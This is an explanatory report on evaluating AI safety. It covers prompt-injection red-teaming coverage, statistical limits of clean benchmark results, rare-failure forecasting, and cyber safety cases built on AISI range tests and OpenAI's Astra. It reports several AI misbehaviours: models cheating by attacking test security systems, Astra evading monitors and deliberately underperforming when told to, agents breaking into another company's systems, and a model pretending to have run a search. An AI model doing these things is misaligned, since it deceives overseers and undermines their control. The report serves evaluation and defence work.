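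Narrow attacks can also make poor training data. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which a small open model, Qwen3-4B, was trained to resist injections. The training data included examples from an attacker that learned by trial and error, but these clustered on two templates. After training, the success rate of one attack family that the model had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

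In the same pilot, the training helped overall, lowering the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%. The model became weaker against just one attack family, but a developer who looked only at the average would miss this.

### Failures that are not on the list

A taxonomy contains only the techniques its creators thought of, so an agent could withstand all 34 and still be vulnerable to one that isn't listed. This is a serious objection to using coverage in a safety case, and Damianakis and Psounis partly accept it. They expect others to revise PIAtlas, including its six classes, and note that AutoPI's coverage figures will change as the list grows.

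One remedy is to invite people to attack an agent in any way they like. The AutoPI tests included scenarios from IPI Arena, a benchmark that grew out of a public competition. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six classes, while people who faced a live defence used structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering far more often than curated collections do. Testers could also check a taxonomy, much as Waymo checked its catalogue, by reporting what share of a contest's winning attacks fit no unit. A contest does not guarantee variety, though, because contestants who want to win may repeat whatever works.

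Another remedy is to reward an attack program for novelty. He, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each injection, and built a dictionary of recurring strategies from the descriptions. The program received a larger reward for injections that fit the dictionary poorly. They then trained defenders on successive batches of its attacks, and the success rate of an unseen attack family fell from 50% to 20%. Without the novelty reward, it rose from 20% to 25%. However, the run with the novelty reward started from a much weaker defender, and the final success rates differ by only five percentage points. The method can add strategies that nobody had listed, but the dictionary starts from known attacks.

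*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search that had to be diverse and cover six threat categories. The search found 47 failures in one open model, including 12 new attack patterns, while human experts with the same budget found 12 failures. However, the researchers had chosen the six categories beforehand.

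Waymo tracks how often it still discovers new scenarios, and red teams can turn a similar count into an estimate of what they have missed. Ecologists do this with species. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is:

chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of successes

If 200 successful attacks include 12 kinds that appear only once, the estimate is 12 / 200, or 6%. A related formula, by the statistician Anne Chao, gives a rough lower bound on how many kinds are missing. The bound is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by double the number seen twice. If 8 kinds appear twice, the bound is 144 / 16 = 9 kinds.

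Both formulas assume that each success is a random draw from a stable population. AutoPI's results show how a repetitive search can make an incomplete list of techniques look complete. In one version, the program only reworked the benchmark's standard attack. All 20 techniques used in its successes had appeared by the hundredth attempt per scenario, and the next 429 attempts added none. The broader search had found 24 techniques by attempt 100 and 31 by attempt 529, and the two searches together found 32. A flat curve may therefore show only that one search method has stopped finding new techniques. The broader search's count can never exceed 34.

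These estimates are most useful as a warning. If the red team is still often finding new kinds of attack, the developer has good reason not to rely on the tests yet. If it has stopped finding them, a sceptical reviewer would want to see the same result from a second red team that works differently.

### Varying the setting as well as the attack

Even a complete list of attack texts would leave out the situations in which an agent reads them. He, Mitra and colleagues compared the attack program ASPIRE with three others. Those three kept the benchmark's user tasks fixed and rewrote only the injected text, and they succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests. ASPIRE also writes the user's request and chooses the harm and where to hide the injected text, and its success rates ranged from 15.9% to 54.1%. Some of this gap may exist because ASPIRE can pick harms that are easier to cause, but a developer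 who had run only the fixed tasks would still have thought the agent nearly immune.

When several agents work together, the rules they work under matter too. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, changes one rule at a time and keeps the models, their goals and the task the same. In Chen's game, three agents each hold some resources and choose how much to put towards a shared target. If they fall short, the agent eliminated is the poorest, the richest, one chosen at random or one chosen by vote, depending on the rule. Under a fifth rule, no agent is eliminated until the final round, when all of them are eliminated if they have failed.

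Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models. Depending on the model, the average share of agents eliminated was 22 to 58 percentage points higher under the least safe rule than under the safest. No rule was safest for every model. The rule that the richest agent drops out was the safest for Gemini 3 Pro but the least safe of the five for four other models. The wording of a rule also mattered. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, the targeted agent dropped out 22% of the time when the rule did not name who would bear the loss and 81% when it did, although the payoffs were identical.

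A game with three agents cannot show how large such effects would be in a shop or a bank, but it does give a good reason to include the rules in the scope of a safety case. Chen proposes approving rules only for a stated context and set of models, with continued monitoring. If a shop used one agent to check for fraud and another to pay refunds, it would need to run new tests after adopting a new rule about which agent bears the cost of a mistake, even if the models had not changed.

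## What a clean result on 520 prompts shows

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests that researchers use to test whether a language model refuses them. Suppose a developer gives a model all 520, collects one answer to each and finds nothing harmful. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how strongly this result would support a safety case. The mathematics is elementary, and Kaur doesn't claim it is new, but developers rarely publish the numbers a reader would need to apply it. In nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials.

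### From no failures to an upper bound

Let p be the model's harm rate, the probability that it answers a prompt harmfully. If the prompts are independent, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is:

P(no harm in n prompts) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 requests would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time (0.999⁵²⁰ = 0.594).

The upper bound is the highest rate, p, at which a clean result would not be surprising. With the usual 5% cut-off, solving (1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. For n prompts, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

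The developer can call 0.57% a 95% upper bound. This means if the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It does not mean the rate has a 95% chance of being lower. The bound is also loose for a public service, because a million similar requests could produce 5,700 harmful answers without contradicting the test.

### How far a clean result should shift an opinion

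A reviewer may want to decide between two possibilities, for example that the model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000, which would be unacceptable, or half that, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clean result is in each case:

Λ = [(1 − p_unsafe) ÷ (1 − p_safe)]ⁿ

The unsafe model passes 59.4% of the time and the safe one 77.1%, so the likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.77. The reviewer multiplies the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio, which lowers a 50% probability to 44%. A single harmful answer would also have left the model's safety uncertain. Its likelihood ratio is 1.54, which would raise the probability from 50% to 61%.

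The same test is much more informative about common failures. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and lowers the probability that the model has the 1% rate from 50% to 7%. Kaur uses this to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless, and adds that at these rates a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as one harmful answer. That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with the 1% rate would average about five harmful answers in 520 prompts. As Kaur acknowledges, seeing only one is therefore itself evidence for the lower rate.

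### Choosing the number of prompts

A developer can calculate in advance how many prompts a clean result would need. If τ is the highest likelihood ratio the developer will accept, then:

n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p_unsafe) ÷ (1 − p_safe)] ≈ −ln τ ÷ (p_unsafe − p_safe)

Kaur derives τ from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release is the cheaper choice, on average, once the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1/L. Since those odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

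τ = 1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. The table compares this standard with a much weaker one that only halves the odds. In each row, the safe model is half as harmful as the unsafe one.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Prompts needed to halve the odds | Prompts needed to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 915 |
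| 0.1% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

AdvBench is too small to meet the 100-fold standard even at a harm rate of 1%, but this depends on the developer's assumptions. If the alternative were a model that never does harm, 459 clean answers would be enough at that rate. If other evidence had already reduced the odds of an unsafe model to 1 to 10, τ would be 0.1 and 458 would be enough. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to assume low odds that it is unsafe, so a reviewer should ask how the developer arrived at them.

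The formula also gives a floor. If N is the largest number of prompts a developer can afford and the safe model is half as harmful as the unsafe one:

lowest harm rate that a clean result can address ≈ −2 ln τ ÷ N

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit. With that many, the floor is about 1.4 in 100,000 for halving the odds and about 9 in 100,000 for the 100-fold standard. Developers with automated graders may be able to run more, but ten times as many prompts lowers the floor only tenfold. Kaur does not claim that the rate of help with, say, biological weapons falls below the floor, because nobody has good estimates of such rates. If a developer suspects that a harm is this rare, Kaur recommends saying that clean results cannot certify its absence and relying on other evidence.

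### The same calculation for cars

Menzel and colleagues thought it too expensive to prove a driverless car safe by driving it. Kalra and Paddock had already calculated the distance required in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

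That is the best case, with no deaths. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles would be enough to test the injury rate. Waymo's driverless cars approached 275 million miles only in mid-2026, long after the company had opened its service to the public.

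*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, criticises this calculation for ignoring everything about a car except its mileage. Its author and colleagues instead ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have from the car's design and earlier tests. That existing confidence plays the role of the prior odds in Kaur's formula. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

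### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. If a model refuses one request for a phishing email, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends calculating the reported figure with a statistical model of the families.

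A failure rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or answers. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave an answer more harmful than a reference refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers among them. Kaur considers the rate per answer more relevant because users receive answers.

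The hypothetical AdvBench test collected only one answer per prompt, which can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A service that handles billions of requests could easily receive the same one 10,000 times, even though few users would ask that often.

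When an expert attacks a model adaptively, planning each message based on the last reply, the whole attack counts as one trial, even if it takes a hundred messages. A second trial has to start again without using anything learned in the first. Kaur considers miscounting trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formulas in their own favour.

### What a failed attack is worth

One well-designed campaign can still be worth thousands of fixed prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ. Kaur illustrates this with invented success rates:

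| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Failed campaigns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

In the first row, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 harmless answers to do the same at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. In the last row, the campaign breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, so its failure doesn't change the odds. This could happen if the scoring counts harmless answers as harmful. All three campaigns have the same attack success rate against an unsafe model, so that rate alone cannot show which is worth running.

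To estimate q₁, testers run the whole campaign against a positive control, such as the copy of the refund agent without its approval rule, and count how often it succeeds. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such controls but almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is harder because testers need a model they already know is acceptable. The calculation also overstates the evidence from a failed attack if the model being tested behaves well only because it recognises the test.

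### Test prompts and real requests

Even a perfect statistical result applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is unsurprising because most people do not ask chatbots for harmful things. The comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers send, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

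Wording also makes a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst of 25 versions. A clean result on the original wording would not have revealed this higher probability.

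*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how OpenAI's test results compared with what happened after release. One of OpenAI's standard tests uses prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Four models of the GPT-5 series gave no unsafe answers about extremism in this test, but in real use they gave 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 answers. These rates are low but differ widely, even though all four models had the same test score.

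Williams and colleagues tried to close this gap by testing on real conversations. They took chats with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the reply. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction 12 times and the standard test 7 times. The predicted rates were less reliable. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

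Even with more realistic prompts, sample size limits how rare a failure a test can detect. With about 700,000 real answers from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 answers. That figure assumes their automated audit finds any misbehaviour that appears ten times. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

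### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get past this limit by estimating how often each prompt would produce the harmful behaviour if sent repeatedly, instead of recording only whether it did. Even when a test produces no harmful answers, these estimates can show that some prompts came much closer than others to producing one, and the researchers extrapolate from the closest prompts.

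Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst prompt in 100 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. That last prompt would succeed about once in 60 attempts, although no prompt in the test succeeded more often than once in 10,000.

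To fit this pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The forecast assumes that ln S(ψ) follows a straight line, aψ + b. The forecast for the worst of n prompts is the score at which S equals 1/n, which is −(ln n + b) ÷ a. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other rare extremes, gives some reason to expect a straight line for many distributions but does not guarantee one.

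The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models with machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the result for the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. To save computing, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

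The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that users do not adapt their requests to the model, but attackers do adapt. The forecast is also based on only ten scores, so a different sample of prompts can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues never checked it on a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test, while a public model may receive billions of queries.

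Several papers from 2026 improve the measurements used in such a forecast. Angell and colleagues alter a model internally so that it does harm more often, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method estimates the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. It needs a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of samples, but requires access to the model's weights. Their forecasts of the worst prompt were accurate, but the test was easy because the forecast covered only about twice as many prompts as the test set, and both sets came from the same pool of rephrased questions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to measure individual rare events, whose results could also be used in the forecast.

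In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event without access to the weights by breaking the event into steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. By searching near the prompts that passed each step, they needed as few as 200 queries. But they applied the method to runaway length and repetition, where severity is easy to measure by degrees, and they generated the prompts artificially. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

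*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the extrapolation on real prompts that a chat dataset had marked as toxic, and it did worse. The test measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes, and the largest underestimate was by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Each forecast used only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used. With 5,000 prompts, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five other measures, so the method does not always underestimate the risk.

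Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the errors partly to chance and partly to two conditions that may not hold. The highest scores must continue along a straight line, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. They show the second condition failing in a game where a model has to keep a password secret and about 0.3% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one, and the forecast is then far too low. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to delay a release, but a low one only weakly supports a safety case unless the developer can also show that the test included every important kind of attack.

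Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leak far less likely. The first attempts on the toxic prompts ruined the models, which answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version left the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of about three. Training against a risk score can also make the score misleading, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply, where the score does not register it. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements that were not used in training.

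## The cyberattack case that rested on inability

If a model is too weak to help with a cyberattack, its developer does not need to forecast how often it would agree to help. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out what a developer would have to prove to rely on this argument. They chose inability because it was the simplest argument and developers were already relying on it, often without saying so. Less than two years later, OpenAI could no longer use it for its strongest model at the highest level of cyber risk in its policy.

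### From an attacker to a test score

The top claim in the template is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk after release. Goemans and colleagues don't attach a probability to this claim because they think nobody can yet convert test scores into a reliable estimate of harm. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. A developer can test for conventional attacks before release, but has to monitor for novel ones afterwards and be ready to revise the safety case or take the model offline.

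To test for conventional attacks, the developer first chooses an actor, a method and a target. The template has seven tiers of actor, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. Methods include phishing, writing malware and exploiting software flaws. Targets range from ordinary organisations to heavily protected national infrastructure.

One combination of the three makes a threat model, which Goemans and colleagues call a "risk model". In their main example, the AI model helps a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The help counts as uplift if the analyst becomes as effective as someone in a higher tier. The next tier is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks. The developer must test at least the threat models that require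 the least skill, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The developer next chooses proxy tasks. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. Evaluators set the pass mark by measuring how well people do with only an internet search. In an invented example, non-experts solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices 40%. If non-experts who use the model solve 18%, the model has helped them, but they are still far below the apprentices.

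Testers should also run the model as an agent, because an attacker with some technical skill could build one that does more than a chatbot. The elicitation has to match the attacker in the threat model. To match the most capable attackers, testers try many prompts, give the model tools and train it on worked examples until further effort brings little improvement. If the scores stay below the pass mark, the developer infers that the model cannot provide the uplift. If this holds for every threat model on the list, the developer concludes that the model adds no unacceptable risk from conventional attacks.

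### What would defeat the argument

Each step depends on an assumption that could be false:

| Step | Assumption | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Choose actor, method and target | The list includes every serious combination. | Testers miss a scenario, perhaps because governments keep some attack methods secret. |
| Derive the threat model | Harm comes from people who move up a tier. | A criminal stays in the same tier but attacks far more often, or the AI system attacks without a person. |
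| Choose proxy tasks | A model that fails the tasks would fail at the real act. | The tasks are harder than the real act, or they test skills separately that are dangerous in combination. |
| Test with strong elicitation | Testers get as much out of the model as attackers would. | Attackers have better tools or training data, or the model deliberately underperforms. |
| Infer that the risk is acceptable | Acceptable risks remain acceptable when added together. | Many small risks add up to a large one. |

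If the proxy tasks are easier than a real attack, a model may pass them without being dangerous, and the developer adds safeguards it did not need. A dangerous model may fail tasks that are harder than a real attack, and the developer then releases it without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on, and they recommend outside checks on the choice of tasks.

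People usually learn to find simple flaws before they learn to attack a whole network, but a model may learn these skills in a different order. If a model fails at the "easiest" threat model, which is the easiest for a person, that is therefore limited evidence that it would fail at the others.

### Two simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack safely. Unlike separate capture-the-flag challenges, a range tests whether a model can combine many skills in one long attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network.

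Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, became the first to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Even one success would have refuted an inability argument for networks of this kind, since an attacker can try repeatedly. A smaller test might have missed this capability, because if the true success rate is 30%, five attempts will all fail 17% of the time (0.7⁵ = 0.168). Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process in each attempt, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score.

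AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", tests attacks on the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI did not treat this as evidence that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A developer who had based an inability argument on Cooling Tower in April would have had to withdraw it about a month later.

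These ranges had no active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, the simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as the institute's hardest so far, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

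Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to take administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave it no further guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
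|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The calculation for clean results also applies to a run of successes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even the least skilled attackers in the 2024 template could afford five median runs with their $1,000, but they would still need a connection to the target network and a version of the model without safeguards. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

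### From Zero Energy to real networks

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. This is right for testing an inability argument, which cannot rely on safeguards. But the success rates don't measure what a member of the public could do with the released models.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limit. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the range had automated protection on its computers but nobody, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A security team would have had 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Some evidence also suggests that the models are relatively weak at avoiding detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on tasks that involve finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, they scored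 52% and 51% respectively.

A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They could make their traffic look as if it came from inside the network, which let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The runs are therefore poor evidence that the models could get through a company's outer defences, but better evidence of what could happen after an attacker gets in some other way, such as with a stolen password.

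Other differences make it hard to say whether a real network would be easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy was small, lacked the most recent software updates and had one Windows security feature turned off because it didn't work well in the simulation. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. On the other hand, it had no staff to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real company. According to Zorz, AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

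The tests show that these models can take over a carefully secured network from a favourable starting point when nobody is defending it. They do not measure how often an attack on a bank, for example, would succeed. But the developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, and these results would make it very hard to argue that either model is incapable of a serious attack.

### When OpenAI could no longer rule it out

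OpenAI had given up that argument for GPT-6 Astra in August, almost four months before AISI published its results. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds for cyberattacks, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, at every level of severity and without human intervention.
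- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the judgement of experts. OpenAI could no longer argue convincingly that Astra was below the threshold, though it had not yet found that Astra met it.

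The argument from inability had already stopped working at the High threshold, which is below Critical. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and it had also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. For those models, inability could support only the claim that they had not reached Critical.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, run by experts, it discovered flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

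Irregular agreed that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks against "fully hardened" targets. The two findings may be compatible, because "hardened" has no standard measure and the testers may have used different targets. A developer whose threshold depends on the word "hardened" should specify which systems count as hardened.

### The argument for releasing Astra

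OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI accepts that the model is capable of serious cyber harm. The argument for release is that safeguards make this harm sufficiently unlikely, whether a person misuses the model or the model acts harmfully on its own.

For misuse, OpenAI relies on a safeguards argument. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added automated classifiers to detect abuse, and initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In a set of jailbreak tests on cyber topics, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, because if an attacker had an 8.5% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 59%. OpenAI's case therefore also depends on the classifiers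 and access limits.

For harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI combines a trustworthiness argument with an oversight argument. The trustworthiness evidence includes a test that OpenAI designed after agents in an earlier cyber test broke into another company's systems. The test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Sol's attempts serve as a positive control for Astra's null result because they show that the test can elicit this behavior. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

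The oversight argument relies on automated monitors that read Astra's written reasoning, check its actions and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall, so the evasion results are more about what Astra can do when instructed than what it tends to do.

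They also matter for any future inability argument. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately fail a test. They recommended training the model on the test tasks as a check, but warned that this might not bring out every hidden ability. A developer who reports that a model of Astra's strength failed a test now needs stronger evidence that the model was trying.

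Because the safety case no longer rests on inability, it also depends on keeping the model's files secure. A model that is too weak to cause harm is still too weak if someone steals a copy, but Astra's classifiers, monitors and access limits work only while OpenAI controls the model and keeps them running. OpenAI encrypts the files and restricts who can use them.

### A margin, an expiry date and a trigger

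An inability argument needs a margin between what the model achieved in tests and what would be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting conservative thresholds, so that an attacker with better tools or training data than the testers would still stay below the dangerous level. In the invented example, apprentices solved 40% of the challenges, so a developer might give up the inability argument once non-experts with the model solve 25%.

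It also needs an expiry date, because progress uses up the margin. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks, measured by how long they take human experts, that models can complete with 80% reliability. If this length keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous task length ÷ current task length)

If a developer's best model can complete five-hour tasks and the developer considers 20-hour tasks dangerous, the margin is two doublings. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every 8 months, which would give the developer 16 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would leave 9.4 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models then exceeded those projections. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive,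 Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer.

The formula describes progress from one model to the next. A single model improves after release only as people find better ways to use it, so a safety case for that model may last longer. But its developer cannot know in advance how much those methods will improve. The expiry date is best understood as the latest date for new tests, since the argument may fail sooner. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

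Evidence against the argument can appear before the expiry date, so the developer also needs a trigger for withdrawing the argument early. The 2024 template includes procedures for revising the safety case and taking the model offline, but it ties them to novel attacks and does not specify which results should trigger them. Goemans and colleagues themselves warn that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. Naming the triggering result in advance makes it harder for the developer to give in to those incentives. For example, the developer could commit to limiting access to vetted users within a day if any tester gets the model to complete a network like The Last Ones even once.

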